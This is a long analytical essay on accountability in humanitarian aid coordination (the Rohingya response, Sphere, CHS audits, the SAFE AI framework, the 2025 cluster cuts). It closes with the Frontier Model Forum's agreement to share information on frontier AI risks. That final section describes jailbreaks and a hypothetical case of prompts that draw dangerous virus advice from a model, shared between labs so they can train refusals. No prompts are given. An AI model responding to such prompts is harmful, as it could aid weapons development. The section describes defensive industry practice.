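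Other aid organizations accepted UNHCR's mandate in principle but did little to support its claim. They needed the government's permission to work, and they competed with UNHCR for money. Some also distrusted it. Many people thought UNHCR had been complicit when Bangladesh forced Rohingya to return to Myanmar after the earlier influxes, and its staff had a reputation in Cox's Bazar for lecturing colleagues and withholding information.

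When UNHCR moved refugees to a new site in 2018, it bypassed the agreed procedure for deciding which organizations would run services there. The move went fairly smoothly, and a comparable one by an agency that followed the procedure went less well, so the procedure evidently did not guarantee a better result for refugees. But UNHCR was losing goodwill that it needed. When it and the government began issuing identity cards in June 2018, many refugees suspected that the cards were linked to plans to send them back, and UNHCR had few allies to help reassure them. Only about 13,000 refugees had completed the process when the evaluators wrote.

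The argument about accountability is also weaker than it appears. Sida and colleagues agreed that collective leadership had made it harder to know whom to hold responsible, but they also noted that there were very few cases in recent decades of anyone holding an aid agency to account. A single lead makes it clear whose conduct to judge, but the three-part test also requires that someone be able to impose a penalty.

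### Disputes that nobody settled

The older dispute in DR Congo and Chad, over whether to give aid by status or by need, was similar but smaller. Suppose a displaced family is staying with a village family that has just as little food. The displaced family has a special claim if aid goes by status, as UNHCR wanted, but both families have the same claim if it goes by need. A cluster can't plan a distribution in that village until it knows which rule applies.

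Steets and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the conflict was undermining attempts at common strategies and "cannot be solved locally". Yet clusters in the same two countries had agreed on many other things, including a standard kit for farmers and a common approach to child protection in Chad, and a standard set of household goods and a shared way of analyzing food shortages in DR Congo.

An agency can accept a different farming kit more easily than a different view of whom it exists to help, because changing the kit doesn't compromise its purpose. Its staff in a provincial town have no authority to change whom it serves, so they agree on what they can and refer the rest to their superiors. AI companies could get stuck in the same way if their staff agreed on a form for reporting dangerous faults but not on whether such a fault should delay a product.

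Referring a dispute to a higher level works only if someone at that level can decide it. Steets and colleagues recommended that the global clusters take up the question of status and need. But the global clusters cannot command their members either, and UNHCR, a party to the dispute, leads the global protection cluster.

In Bangladesh the heads of the agencies did act, but they divided the leadership instead of deciding which agency should lead. The IASC, which was formally accountable for such decisions, never discussed the matter. A discussion might have changed little, because the heads of the disputing agencies would have taken part. But UNICEF had concerns about the arrangement and could have asked for a discussion, and Sida and Schenkenberg wondered why it had not.

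In October 2018 IOM, UNHCR, ICVA and the UN Development Programme reviewed the structure. They proposed merging the many sectors and working groups into four, but a year later the agencies in Dhaka still showed little sign of agreeing. Relations had nevertheless improved by then, and the argument over leadership had largely calmed down without anyone ruling on it. The agencies had simplified the coordinator's reporting lines, and staff in Cox's Bazar said they were moving toward running the settlement as one camp, although they had not formalized this.

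Large emergencies normally lead to a joint review of how the agencies performed together. The Rohingya response never became a formal item on the IASC's agenda in 2017 or 2018, so nothing triggered one. Some people informally suggested a joint evaluation in autumn 2017, but most of those involved thought relations between the agencies were too sensitive.

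## Voluntary standards in aid work, from Sphere to rules for using AI

Relations between the agencies were too sensitive for a joint evaluation of the Rohingya response, but two decades earlier donors and agencies had carried one out after a far deadlier crisis. In July 1994, after the genocide in Rwanda, about 850,000 people fled to Goma, in what is now DR Congo, within four days. Cholera and dysentery spread through the camps. By the end of the year, some 80,000 people had died in camps for refugees and displaced people.

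John Borton led the evaluation's study of humanitarian aid. In Sphere's interview *20 years after Rwandan genocide* (2014), he said that most agencies had done good work, but that some "really just should not have been there". Goma had an airport nearby, huge media coverage and a weak government, so almost anyone could arrive in a cargo plane and set up as a humanitarian NGO. His team came across one NGO that had left people on drips unattended during the cholera outbreak and had probably contributed to avoidable deaths.

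The team's draft report in October 1995 recommended a system for accrediting NGOs, which caused a lot of argument. The team still believed accreditation was necessary but accepted that it would be better not to impose an outside regulator, so the final report in 1996 offered a choice between accreditation and self-regulation by NGO networks. Waldman's *The Sphere Project* quotes the evaluators' complaint that agencies lacked "consistent working definitions" even for basic ideas such as preparedness.

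The NGOs regulated themselves. Some of the largest were already discussing common standards, and Peter Walker, who started that work with Nicholas Stockton of Oxfam, told Sphere that the work began before the evaluation. But both men sat on the evaluation's steering committee, and Borton thought the prospect of accreditation spurred their discussions. Both accounts can be true, since the NGOs would probably have written some standards anyway, and the threat of a regulator gave them a good reason to finish.

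### Fifteen liters of water

The result was Sphere, which NGOs and the Red Cross and Red Crescent founded in 1997. Its handbook sets minimum standards for water and sanitation, food, shelter and health care. The Sphere Project describes itself as a voluntary initiative and has no members, so it cannot expel anyone. But it has wide support, and people from more than 450 organizations in at least 65 countries contributed to the 2018 edition, according to Sphere (2018).

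The handbook distinguishes standards, which state in general terms what people should have, from indicators, which show whether they have it. Sphere's *Water supply standard 1* is that all people can get enough water, safely and fairly, to drink, cook and keep clean. Its best-known indicator is that average use in any household is at least 15 liters per person per day. Another is that no household is more than 500 meters from a water point.

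Fifteen liters is a survival-level figure, and Sphere's *Standard Requirements* recommends up to 20 where the climate is extreme or many people have medical needs. UNICEF's *Core Commitments for Children* allows an initial minimum of 7.5 liters, rising to at least 15. A month after the earthquake, people in Haiti were receiving five liters a day, less than either minimum, even though water was the best-run part of that response. Comparing the supply with the standard showed how much more water the agencies still had to provide, though not whether they were doing their job well.

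The 15-liter figure is not a biological threshold either. *Up to standard* (2017), an ALNAP webinar for aid workers, addressed where such numbers came from and whether they rested on formal evidence. *Are humanitarian standards scientific* (2021) argues that humanitarian knowledge, with Sphere as the main example, combines academic knowledge with politics. A number that many agencies have negotiated can still be useful because it lets them compare camps.

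Some cluster members resisted the figure of 15 liters per person a day because they understandably feared tension with people living nearby. Suppose a camp of 20,000 people lies next to villages where 10,000 people manage on eight liters a day each. To meet the indicator, an agency would have to supply the camp with 300,000 liters a day, perhaps from the same groundwater that the villagers use. The villagers would then see newcomers receive almost twice as much water as they do. The agency could instead keep the camp at eight liters per person, or it could bring the villages up to 15, which would take another 70,000 liters a day.

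Supplying the villages is surely better if the agency can afford it and there is enough water. The standard arguably requires this already, since "all people" includes the villagers. But the agency's grant may cover only the camp.

Walker might have replied that the members who resisted had mistaken the indicator for the standard. He told Sphere that 15 liters was only "a suggested indicator", and he regretted not doing more to make people consider the context. In its short handbook, Sphere (2026) tells readers to consult the full edition's guidance before using any of the numbers.

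### Do minimum standards replace judgment?

Doctors Without Borders and Groupe URD, a French research group, raised a broader objection to the first edition. They argued that every crisis is different, that humanitarian work is deeply political, and that standards would turn it into a technocratic business of delivering supplies if agencies weren't careful.

Goma illustrates what they meant. The refugees there included people who had carried out the genocide, and agencies later realized that they had been feeding the killers. Some agencies withdrew, but most stayed because they thought the majority of the refugees needed them. An agency could have met every standard for food and water and still faced this choice, which the standards could not settle.

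Walker called this "a really strong argument" and said it had led to better standards and training. He also thought that experienced aid workers were probably working to standards already, and that newcomers most needed written ones because they should not have to learn by making mistakes on vulnerable people. The argument is convincing about competence, since a rule against leaving patients unattended on drips needs little interpretation. But it doesn't address the point about politics, and minimum standards probably can't address it either.

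Box-ticking becomes a greater danger when funding depends on meeting the standards, because staff have a reason to reach 15 liters even where the money would do more good elsewhere. For most of Sphere's history, however, the more common problem may have been that nobody checked whether agencies met the standards. Borton told Sphere he wondered how many agencies monitored their work against the standards and shared the results. Some donors required such reports, but most did not.

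Borton still wanted accreditation, and he was also depressed by Haiti in 2010, when unqualified agencies flew in and set up programs as they had in Goma. Self-regulation works on organizations that volunteer for it, and an NGO that leaves patients on drips is unlikely to volunteer.

### Who checks, and how many have agreed to it

The Core Humanitarian Standard (CHS), launched in 2014, covers how an organization treats people more than what it supplies. Its nine commitments include coordinating aid with others and handling complaints properly. The original version had 62 indicators, and CHS Alliance's *Management Response Plan Verification Review* reports that this discouraged some organizations from having their work checked. The 2024 revision also has nine commitments, with a new set of requirements under them.

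Clusters never developed a way to monitor their members' standards, but the CHS Alliance, a membership body that promotes the CHS, has. The table gives the counts from the Alliance's *Accountability in Action* (2026).

| Form of checking | Who judges the organization | Organizations, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-assessment | The organization itself, through surveys and a review of its documents | 112 |
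| Validated self-assessment | The organization, with a limited outside check | Full launch planned for 2026 |
| Peer assessment | Assessors from a network of peers | Program stopped in early 2025 |
| Independent verification | An outside auditor, who checks that it is making progress | 35 |
| Certification | An outside auditor, who checks every year that it complies | 47 |

The CHS Alliance confirms that an organization has followed the self-assessment procedure, but it doesn't evaluate the quality of the data. Independent verification and certification both involve an audit by the Humanitarian Quality Assurance Initiative (HQAI). Its auditors read documents, sample country programs, and interview staff, partners and people receiving aid, then score each indicator from 0 to 4. An organization under independent verification promises to correct its most serious weaknesses within three years.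 A certified organization that scores 0 on any indicator loses its certificate, at least until it fixes the problem.

Peer assessment would have come closest to the peer accountability that worked fairly well in clusters. The Alliance launched a network of peer assessors at the end of 2024, but US funding cuts forced it to stop the network within months. In late 2025 members started "Country Cooperatives", in which organizations in the same country learn from one another, but the Alliance is still looking for money for collective assessments.

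In all, 194 organizations had completed some form of check, while 491 had endorsed the standard. The Alliance requires its members to be checked, but at least 86 of its 280 members were not among the 194, although 38 members had joined only that year. National NGOs were also underrepresented. National and local NGOs made up 60 percent of the members, but only 45 of the 194 checked organizations were national NGOs.

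These numbers are small compared with the 19,000 partners that clusters counted in 2024. Even if half of that figure were double counting, the certified organizations would be about one in 200. But they include large agencies, such as the Norwegian Refugee Council, so their share of the aid people receive must be much higher.

### Does checking change what organizations do?

A review for the CHS Alliance (2019) found that the Alliance could do more to document how verification affected organizations' work and the people they served. The main evidence since then comes from the *HQAI & CHS Alliance Impact Study* (2024), which examined 89 audit reports on 43 organizations and self-assessments by 104.

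Average scores rose on all nine commitments between the first audit and the next. They rose by 10 percent among organizations under independent verification and by 4 percent among certified ones, which had started higher. HQAI's later analysis of 12 organizations, *Improvement of audit scores*, found that average scores rose by 13 percent over three years. The score for handling complaints, usually the lowest, rose by 22 percent, from 1.6 to about 1.95, still just below the 2 needed to conform to the standard.

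These results are encouraging, but they don't show that audits caused the improvement or, most importantly, that higher scores meant better aid. Neither analysis had a comparison group of similar, unaudited organizations. Organizations also learn what auditors look for and may get better at showing it. Two of the 2024 study's three authors worked for HQAI, which sells the audits, or audited on its behalf.

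The study is more revealing about self-assessment, which produced scores about 10 percent higher than auditors gave at a first certification audit and 20 percent higher than at a first independent verification. On complaints, the gaps were 25 and 39 percent. The method may explain some of this, because the self-assessment scores came partly from surveys of staff opinion and the scales differed slightly. The organizations may also have differed. But the gap was widest on complaints, where staff are probably least likely to know what people outside the organization think of it.

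The researchers' definition of accountability included sanctions, but when they matched the standard's indicators to that definition, they listed none under sanctions for accountability to people affected by a crisis or to peers. An auditor can withdraw a certificate, but people receiving aid cannot impose a penalty.

Donors can press aid organizations to adopt the Core Humanitarian Standard (CHS). "Donors hold the levers," said a manager quoted in CHS Alliance's *World Vision International on its verification renewal*. CHS Alliance's *CHS External Recognition* (2024) reports that Luxembourg funds only certified humanitarian organizations and that Ireland requires at least a self-assessment for one of its main grant schemes. By the end of 2025, 12 donors required or formally requested use of the CHS, and another 15 donors and other bodies recognized it. Britain had simplified its checks for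 certified organizations, and Sweden offered to pay up to 80 percent of the cost of certification.

The Misconduct Disclosure Scheme is narrower and has clearer effects. Aid organizations use this voluntary scheme to share information about job applicants' past sexual misconduct, so that offenders can't quietly move from one employer to another. By the end of 2025, 382 organizations were using it. They checked more than 29,000 recruitments that year and have rejected 677 applications since the scheme began. It works better than much broader standards because the employer that receives the information can act on it at once by not hiring the applicant.

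### Aid organizations as buyers of AI

Aid organizations wrote Sphere and the CHS about their own work, but with AI they depend on technology that outside companies build and can change. The International Rescue Committee, a large NGO, has tested AI on Signpost, a service that has given information to more than 20 million people since 2015. In early pilots, the systems raised staff productivity by nearly 70 percent and met the organization's quality standards about 75 percent of the time. That may be good enough when staff read every answer before sending it, but it would be dangerous if wrong answers went straight to a refugee looking for a doctor.

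Many organizations have fewer safeguards. CDAC Network's *Governance, procurement and the frontline* reports that speakers at a Geneva panel said much of the sector's AI use was unapproved. Staff use public tools to translate documents or assess needs because their employers offer no approved alternative. A study by LSE (2026) for ACCORD found a similar gap between practice and rules. ACCORD handles information about refugees' countries of origin, which officials use in asylum decisions.

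The CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, think organizations can't solve this on their own. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argue in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that even the best-governed agency cannot independently verify its own claims, give assurance to outside partners, or close gaps in accountability when it can't fully see how a vendor's system works. They conclude that if the most capable agency can't do these things, the gap is structural.

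This shows that agencies need outside auditors, but not that they need a common standard, since each could hire its own auditor. There are better reasons for a common standard. Refugees often deal with several agencies at once, and donors can't easily compare evidence when every agency has designed its own. A vendor can also ignore one small customer more easily than fifty with the same demands. McElhinney and colleagues' comparison with aircraft and medicines is weaker, because regulators in those industries can ground a plane or ban a drug.

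### What SAFE AI asks for

The UK government funded the Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI (SAFE AI) for humanitarians using AI. The framework is free to use and creates no binding obligations. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) set out version 1.1 in May, and version 1.2 followed in August.

The amount of work depends on the risk. Using AI to summarize internal notes falls in the lowest tier, and an organization can finish the process in a day or two. If AI influences which people get help first but staff still decide, the process takes one to two weeks. The highest tier covers AI that directly affects people's access to aid, protection or information, and it has no fixed timetable. An organization that is unsure which tier applies should choose the higher one.

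Suppose an agency wants a chatbot that tells refugees which clinics are open. The chatbot belongs in the highest tier, because a wrong answer could send a sick person to a closed clinic. The agency first asks whether it needs AI and names one person responsible for the system. It then identifies the risks and designs the system with refugees' help. Next it chooses a supplier and tests the chatbot with refugees, who may notice mistakes in their languages that technical staff would miss. Finally, it launches the chatbot and monitors it.

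At each stage the agency must decide whether to continue, change the design or stop. It records its decisions, test results and safeguards in a "Transparency Card", which it publishes before the launch. Refugees should be able to find out that they are dealing with AI and challenge what it tells them. If every agency completes the same card, a donor can compare the agencies.

McElhinney and colleagues insist that this is not self-assessment, because the standard comes from outside and the evidence is in a form that an auditor could inspect. But organizations that assess themselves against the CHS also use an outside standard, and that is still called self-assessment. SAFE AI will go further only if its second phase, an independent audit function, is funded. McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that internal processes "cannot verify themselves", a concern supported by the generous scores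 that organizations gave themselves under the CHS.

### What depends on the vendor

An agency has most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. McElhinney and colleagues therefore list terms that every AI contract should include:

- notice of material changes to the model or the system
- a right to audit the system during the contract and after it ends
- defined liability for errors that harm people
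- the ability to leave with the agency's data in a usable format
- penalties for serious breaches.

For high-risk systems, the agency should also be able to delay an update until it has checked its effects. If a supplier refuses the minimum terms, the agency should treat the refusal as a "red line".

But an agency may acquire AI without choosing to. Giulio Coppi of Access Now, a digital rights organization, told the Geneva panel that AI usually arrives through a software update, a renewed cloud contract or a feature that is on by default. One organization ran a helpline chatbot that followed fixed rules. A routine vendor update turned it into an AI system, and the organization had to shut the service down. A right to delay updates might have kept the service running, but the contract would have had to include that right before the product contained any AI.

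Agencies also have little bargaining power with technology companies. A few companies control much of the cloud infrastructure agencies use, and some agencies depend on technology companies for donations, which makes it hard to demand penalties from them. The International Rescue Committee, for example, credits partners and supporters including Google.org, Cisco and Anthropic with providing funding, computing, tools or technical help.

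McElhinney and colleagues expect some dominant suppliers to refuse requests for information, and recommend that agencies jointly press them to answer. Until the suppliers comply, an agency that respects the red line may have to do without some of the best products. This is hard advice for a local organization with less money and more people to help. Stella Suge of FilmAid Kenya, which communicates in 19 languages with people in refugee camps, told the panel that many such organizations see AI as a necessity. If their managers refuse a contract, staff may use a free chatbot without any contractual protections.

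Open-weight models avoid some of these problems, because an agency can run one on its own computers and no vendor can suddenly change it. But the agency then needs more technical skill and has no supplier to hold responsible. Audit clauses are also limited when the supplier built its product on another company's model. The supplier may not have the records an auditor wants, and checking the model itself would require an audit of its developer.

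CDAC Network's *SAFE AI*, the framework's main page, lists no adopters. Some organizations may be using the framework without being listed, and its first full version is less than a year old. A group of practitioners convened by the network is testing the tools. The CHS dates from 2014 and has only 47 certified organizations, which suggests that few agencies will volunteer for an AI audit unless donors insist. McElhinney and colleagues want donors to ask for evidence at five points, from the first proposal to monitoring after launch. The UK government has called on other donors to align their expectations with the framework, but the pooled funds that pay many local organizations have no conditions on AI.

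## The cluster system under the funding cuts of 2025 and 2026

Pooled funds combine money from several donors, and UN officials distribute it. They became central to aid reform in 2025, when the United States, the largest donor, cut most of its aid. It gave more than $14 billion in humanitarian aid in 2022, around $11 billion in each of the next two years, and $2.7 billion in 2025, according to UN data in Arab News' *US pledges $2 bn for UN aid, with ‘adapt, shrink or die’* (2025). Other governments also cut their aid. The UN appealed for more than $45 billion for 2025 and received about $12 billion.

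Aid reached nearly 98 million people that year, 25 million fewer than in 2024, and many of them got less than agencies had planned. OCHA's *Under fire and under pressure* reports that in the Central African Republic, more than half of those who received aid got a third of the expected amount.

Tom Fletcher, the Emergency Relief Coordinator and head of OCHA, announced a "Humanitarian Reset" on March 10, 2025, about six weeks after the US began suspending its aid. In a letter to the IASC Principals, he asked for the best possible response with the remaining money, reform of how agencies work, and a shift of power to leaders in each country and to the people receiving aid.

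Some of this work began before the cuts. In late 2024, Jan Egeland, who had pushed the clusters through two decades earlier, and Joyce Msuya of OCHA wrote proposals for a simpler system at Fletcher's request. OCHA's *Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan Afghanistan 2026* notes that the Humanitarian Coordinator there started reviewing coordination in November 2024. But ICVA, a global network of NGOs, thought the shortage of money was driving the Reset more than any shared idea of how to improve aid. The timing supports this view, since people had complained about the clusters for years before the Reset.

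### From eleven clusters to eight

In June 2025, Ted Chaiban of UNICEF and Gabriella Waaijman of Save the Children sent the Principals their proposal for simplifying the clusters. They credited the clusters with clearer leadership, better accountability and stronger technical standards, and called them one of the most inclusive parts of the system, with over 20,000 "national entities" taking part. That number seems to be a mistake, because Humanitarian Action counted 20,006 cluster partners of every kind in 2023, including UN agencies and thousands of international NGOs.

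They also described the system as costly, bureaucratic and centered on the UN, but gave no figure for its cost. They recommended analyzing costs and savings only after the Principals had endorsed the plan, so the Principals had to decide without knowing how much the mergers would save.

Chaiban and Waaijman looked for clusters that had the same partners, dealt with the same ministries or delivered aid in the same way. Logistics and emergency telecommunications were easy to pair because WFP led both. Shelter joined camp management and the group on housing and land rights. The plan also merged the protection cluster's separate groups on child protection, gender-based violence and mine action into a single structure.

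They rejected two other mergers, of health with nutrition and of shelter with water, mainly because the organizations involved have different expertise. That reason is sensible, but each merger would have affected a cluster led by UNICEF, Chaiban's employer, and ICVA observed that lead agencies and cluster coordinators had dominated the process.

On June 17, the Principals broadly agreed to simplify the clusters, according to IASC's *Summary Record and Action Points* (2025), and the number fell to eight at the end of the year. A new shelter cluster led by IOM and IFRC replaced two earlier clusters. UNHCR had helped lead both, as an older list from the Logistics Cluster shows, so it gave up a leading role in two sectors and kept protection. Agencies had almost never lost a cluster before, but Chaiban and Waaijman justified this merger as more efficient and did not criticize UNHCR's performance.

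By February 2026 the Global Protection Cluster had combined its groups into one global team, and the IASC issued guidance on the change in March. Progress across countries was less even. In Sudan, one person was already coordinating both shelter and camps by August 2025, according to *SAG Meeting Notes* (2025), the minutes of a cluster advisory group. The agencies' emergency directors had proposed winding down international coordination in eight countries. In three of them, Cameroon, Colombia and Nigeria, the protection clusters were still handing over their work in 2026.

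Staffing probably fell faster than the number of clusters. OCHA's *The Pulse of Coordination 2024* gives forecasts from mid-2025 that the share of clusters with a dedicated coordinator would fall from 64 percent in 2024 to 36 percent by the end of 2025, and that only 25 percent would have dedicated information staff. OCHA also gives 69 percent as the 2024 figure for coordinators, but the forecast drop is large either way. OCHA warned of "a hollowing out of the cluster approach". Merging clusters saves a salary, but the remaining coordinator has more members to deal with and may also have another job in the lead agency.

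### What WHO's evaluators found

The *Formative evaluation of the Global Health Cluster* (2025) is an outside evaluation that WHO commissioned at the request of the cluster's advisory group. It covers September 2014 to May 2025. The evaluators read 179 documents, spoke to 263 people in interviews and group discussions, and ran an online survey with a response rate of 32 percent. They visited Chad, Colombia and DR Congo, and spoke remotely to people in Myanmar, Sudan and Yemen.

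The evaluators found that the cluster's global team had achieved a lot with few resources. It had six core staff and $4.16 million for 2024 and 2025, while country health clusters had 2,072 partners in total. The evaluators thought the cluster had probably improved people's health and helped to prevent deaths. But WHO acknowledges that they could not tell how much, because the cluster had no baseline figures and no system for measuring such results. Steets and colleagues had a similar problem fifteen years earlier, in 2010.

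WHO's separate roles were clear at headquarters but tended to blur within countries, where it sets health standards, runs its own programs and coordinates other organizations. The cluster had also made little progress in preparing national authorities to take over coordination, and that preparation became more urgent as clusters closed. The evaluators counted health clusters in 28 countries in March 2025, and WHO's *Health Cluster Dashboard* (2026) listed 24 clusters or similar groups a year later.

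### What WFP learned about itself

WFP's evaluation office based its synthesis (WFP, 2026) on 65 evaluations completed since 2018, 37 of them about WFP's country programs, and did no new fieldwork. Some of the findings rest on only a few of these evaluations.

WFP coordinated well when it had a clearly defined job. Its logistics cluster supported 1,145 partners in 2024 and repaired about 1,200 kilometers of road in DR Congo. This is probably the easiest kind of coordination, because other organizations wanted the service and could use it without changing their own plans.

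WFP had more trouble when it had to compromise or accept another agency's leadership. In Ukraine it often worked alone on cash payments. The synthesis describes a culture of trying to coordinate first but being willing to "do it alone" if coordination threatened to delay aid. This can be the right choice, since people who need food can't wait for agencies to agree. But WFP was also large enough to act alone. It received 35 to 50 percent of all humanitarian funding in nine countries, and where it chose to work often determined which areas were left for other food agencies.

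The evaluators recommended that WFP present coordination to its staff as "a fundamental requirement", while leaving room for independent action when people's needs demanded it. Managers only partly agreed. WFP's *Management response to the recommendations in the summary report* (2026) lists every planned action as "not started", with deadlines in August and December 2027. The lack of progress means little, because the list dates from May, a month before WFP's board was due to consider the evaluation. The managers' response to one proposal is more telling. They declined to add explaining WFP's coordination choices to annual performance plans, and preferred training and updating a 2013 circular.

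### Which problems have eased

Several of the problems evaluators described in 2010 have persisted. In Ukraine and Mozambique, staff changed often and handed over little to their successors. In four evaluations, partners complained that WFP shared too little information, including about how it decided who should get food. This mattered most when WFP reduced or withdrew its aid, because other agencies might have stepped in if they had known in time. In Ethiopia, organizations competed by paying higher cash-for-work rates, a practice that clusters elsewhere had once agreed to avoid.

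Duplication has become easier to prevent, at least in some places. Agencies in Ukraine used a shared system called Building Blocks to avoid paying the same person general-purpose cash twice. But they did not check these payments against the cash that food cluster members were handing out.

Agencies have also made some progress on whether to give aid by status or by need. In 2023, UNHCR and WFP agreed to assist refugees in South Sudan according to need. UNHCR registered people, and WFP checked who was eligible. They found about 85 percent of households highly vulnerable, so the new rule may have changed little for most refugees, which probably made it easier to accept. The two agencies had a joint office that helped with this kind of work, but it has since closed, although demand for its help was growing, especially where money was short.

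Local organizations take part more than they did but still seldom lead. WHO's evaluators thought decision-making had improved, although local leadership remained limited. In Ukraine, experienced local organizations often had little say in the design of the programs they carried out. People consulted for *Empowering Humanitarian Leadership*, another paper written for the Reset, still complained of language problems, overwhelming international leadership and a lack of results.

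### Money in place of authority

On December 29, 2025, the US pledged an initial $2 billion for UN humanitarian aid in 2026. It had usually funded individual agencies, but chose to send this money through OCHA for use in selected countries. The State Department said that "individual UN agencies will need to adapt, shrink, or die." Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the new model would require the UN to remove duplication and accept new forms of oversight.

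For twenty years the IASC had advised agencies to cooperate, but a Humanitarian Coordinator could do little about an agency that ignored the common plan as long as donors kept paying it. A coordinator who controls the money can pay another agency instead, a power to reward or sanction that clusters have mostly lacked. In the imagined flood, a coordinator with a flexible fund could have paid for trucks in the hills immediately, whatever the charities' own grants allowed.

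*Empowering Humanitarian Leadership* proposed something similar. It recommended putting money under the Humanitarian Coordinator's authority, with an advisory board that included local people, and requiring every UN body in a response to report to the Coordinator on its operations.

The cluster mergers followed from the loss of money, not from the American pledge, which came six months after the Principals had agreed to them. Losing money forces agencies to shrink but doesn't make them cooperate. It may even make them cooperate less, since WFP's evaluators found that competition for funds discouraged joint work. Money with conditions attached could reward cooperation, but the pledge is less than a year old, and the WHO and WFP evaluations mostly cover earlier years.

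A dominant funder can probably make agencies share warehouses, merge offices and stop duplicating each other's work, because it can see whether they have done so and stop paying if they haven't. It will find it harder to get honest information, because an agency that could lose its budget over a bad report has a strong reason to hide problems. It also can't reward results that nobody measures, so without baseline figures for health, it may end up rewarding low costs instead.

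### What agencies give up

Humanitarian agencies are supposed to help people according to need alone. The US chose 17 countries for its initial $2 billion, and WFP notes that only 11 of them were among the 25 in the UN's global appeal for 2026. This left out the other 14 countries in the appeal, at least at first. Jeremy Lewin, the US official responsible for humanitarian aid, said the US would add countries as more money became available.

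Donors have always favored some countries over others, and a pooled fund can reduce the effect. If twenty governments pay into a fund, no single one decides where the money goes. *Empowering Humanitarian Leadership* recommended pooled funds partly for this reason. But pooled funds offer little protection when one government supplies much of the money and chooses the countries. The paper also advised agencies to decline money that undermines humanitarian principles. This is good advice but hard to follow after an appeal that raised barely a quarter of what the UN asked for.

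Depending on a single channel is also risky because the donor can close it. American aid fell by about three-quarters between 2024 and 2025. Fletcher wanted about half of humanitarian funding to go through pooled funds. In June 2025 the Principals supported strengthening these funds, but some worried about overly ambitious targets, and there were calls to keep funding sources varied. Fletcher later called the American pledge a "vote of trust and confidence" in the Reset. He may well be right, but he was not a neutral judge, because the money made his own office more powerful.

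A pooled fund could be an improvement for local organizations. Many donors in Ukraine could not fund national NGOs directly, and a fund managed within the country might reach those NGOs. However, an NGO that the fund turns down may have nowhere else to apply. ICVA called for a balanced mix of funding that would support local groups without displacing other sources.

NGOs also objected to how the IASC was carrying out the Reset. Civil society representatives in West and Central Africa told Fletcher that the consultations he had promised with national NGOs, local authorities and communities "have not been meaningfully conducted". In *What's at stake in the reset*, the Norwegian Refugee Council warned that closing the coordination system in a country would make its crisis less visible and reduce its funding. It accepted closures where needs were lower or others could take over the work.

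Most of the people deciding how to share power already had it. Heads of UN organizations make up most of the IASC's membership, as the German NGO Welthungerhilfe points out. In June 2025 the plan to simplify the clusters had two named leaders and a deadline, while "Putting People First", the first of the Reset's ten items, had no leader and no indicators of progress.

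## Information sharing among AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum

AI companies run the Frontier Model Forum, much as the heads of UN agencies dominate the body that coordinates humanitarian aid. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's executive director still counted six members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his June testimony to a US House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026).

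The Forum doesn't lobby, and according to its *Our mission*, its members' fees pay for it. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. WHO's Global Health Cluster had a similar budget. The Forum's board has one representative from each company, and at least four of the six worked in policy or public affairs. They can put their companies' researchers in touch with one another, but they probably can't delay a product by themselves.

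The Forum shares information, drafts common practices and supports research. The Forum concentrates on severe dangers, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Its four founding companies and several philanthropists set up a $12 million research fund. One of the fund's grants supported a 322-question test of how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research.

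To join, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge their risks, and have a safety process that could lead it to delay or suspend a release. Under the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, it must also promise to fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. Humanitarian clusters are open to far more kinds of organization. A small, selective group can build trust more easily, but this one includes neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer. Some of these absent companies might well meet the technical requirement, because the Forum defines frontier models broadly, as those that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least a year.

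### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it
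- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help develop weapons, attack computer systems or act autonomously.

Suppose researchers at Anthropic find a series of prompts that gets their model to give dangerous advice about a virus. They can send the prompts to the other five companies through the Forum. Google's researchers can then try the prompts on their own model, train it to refuse them and watch for users who attempt them. But Google can't use the finding to advertise its model as safer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all for safety and security.

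The companies' experts and lawyers worked with the Forum for about a year to define the scope and agree on legal protections. The Forum describes its system as confidential and designed to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrain competition. The narrow scope probably helps with antitrust compliance, since none of the three categories covers prices, customers or release dates. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details about how the sharing works.

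Only Forum members receive the information, which excludes hospitals, aid agencies and other deployers, as well as external auditors and outside developers. The agreement also leaves out most everyday harms. If a hospital's chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, the same fault could seriously affect many other hospitals, but the agreement doesn't cover it because it doesn't involve weapons, cyberattacks or a model acting autonomously.

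The Forum regards mandatory incident reporting as a separate matter and takes no part in it. It argues that companies will share less if telling a competitor about a problem also obliges them to tell a regulator. That concern is reasonable, but keeping the two separate means that governments may not hear about a problem that six companies already know about.

### What an outsider can verify

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said this had supported their efforts to make their models safer, and that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and tests for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

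The Forum did not report how many findings the companies had shared, which companies had shared them or what anyone had fixed as a result. Three months before the update, the Future of Life Institute had judged in its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear. The update gave a general answer, which outsiders cannot verify. They also cannot tell whether one company is supplying most of the findings.

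The Forum has good reason not to publish jailbreaks, since attackers could use them. But it could publish how many findings each company has shared and how many of those the recipients have acted on. These counts would be as crude as the 3W table that clusters use, and companies might pad them with trivial findings. They would still show whether all six companies were taking part.

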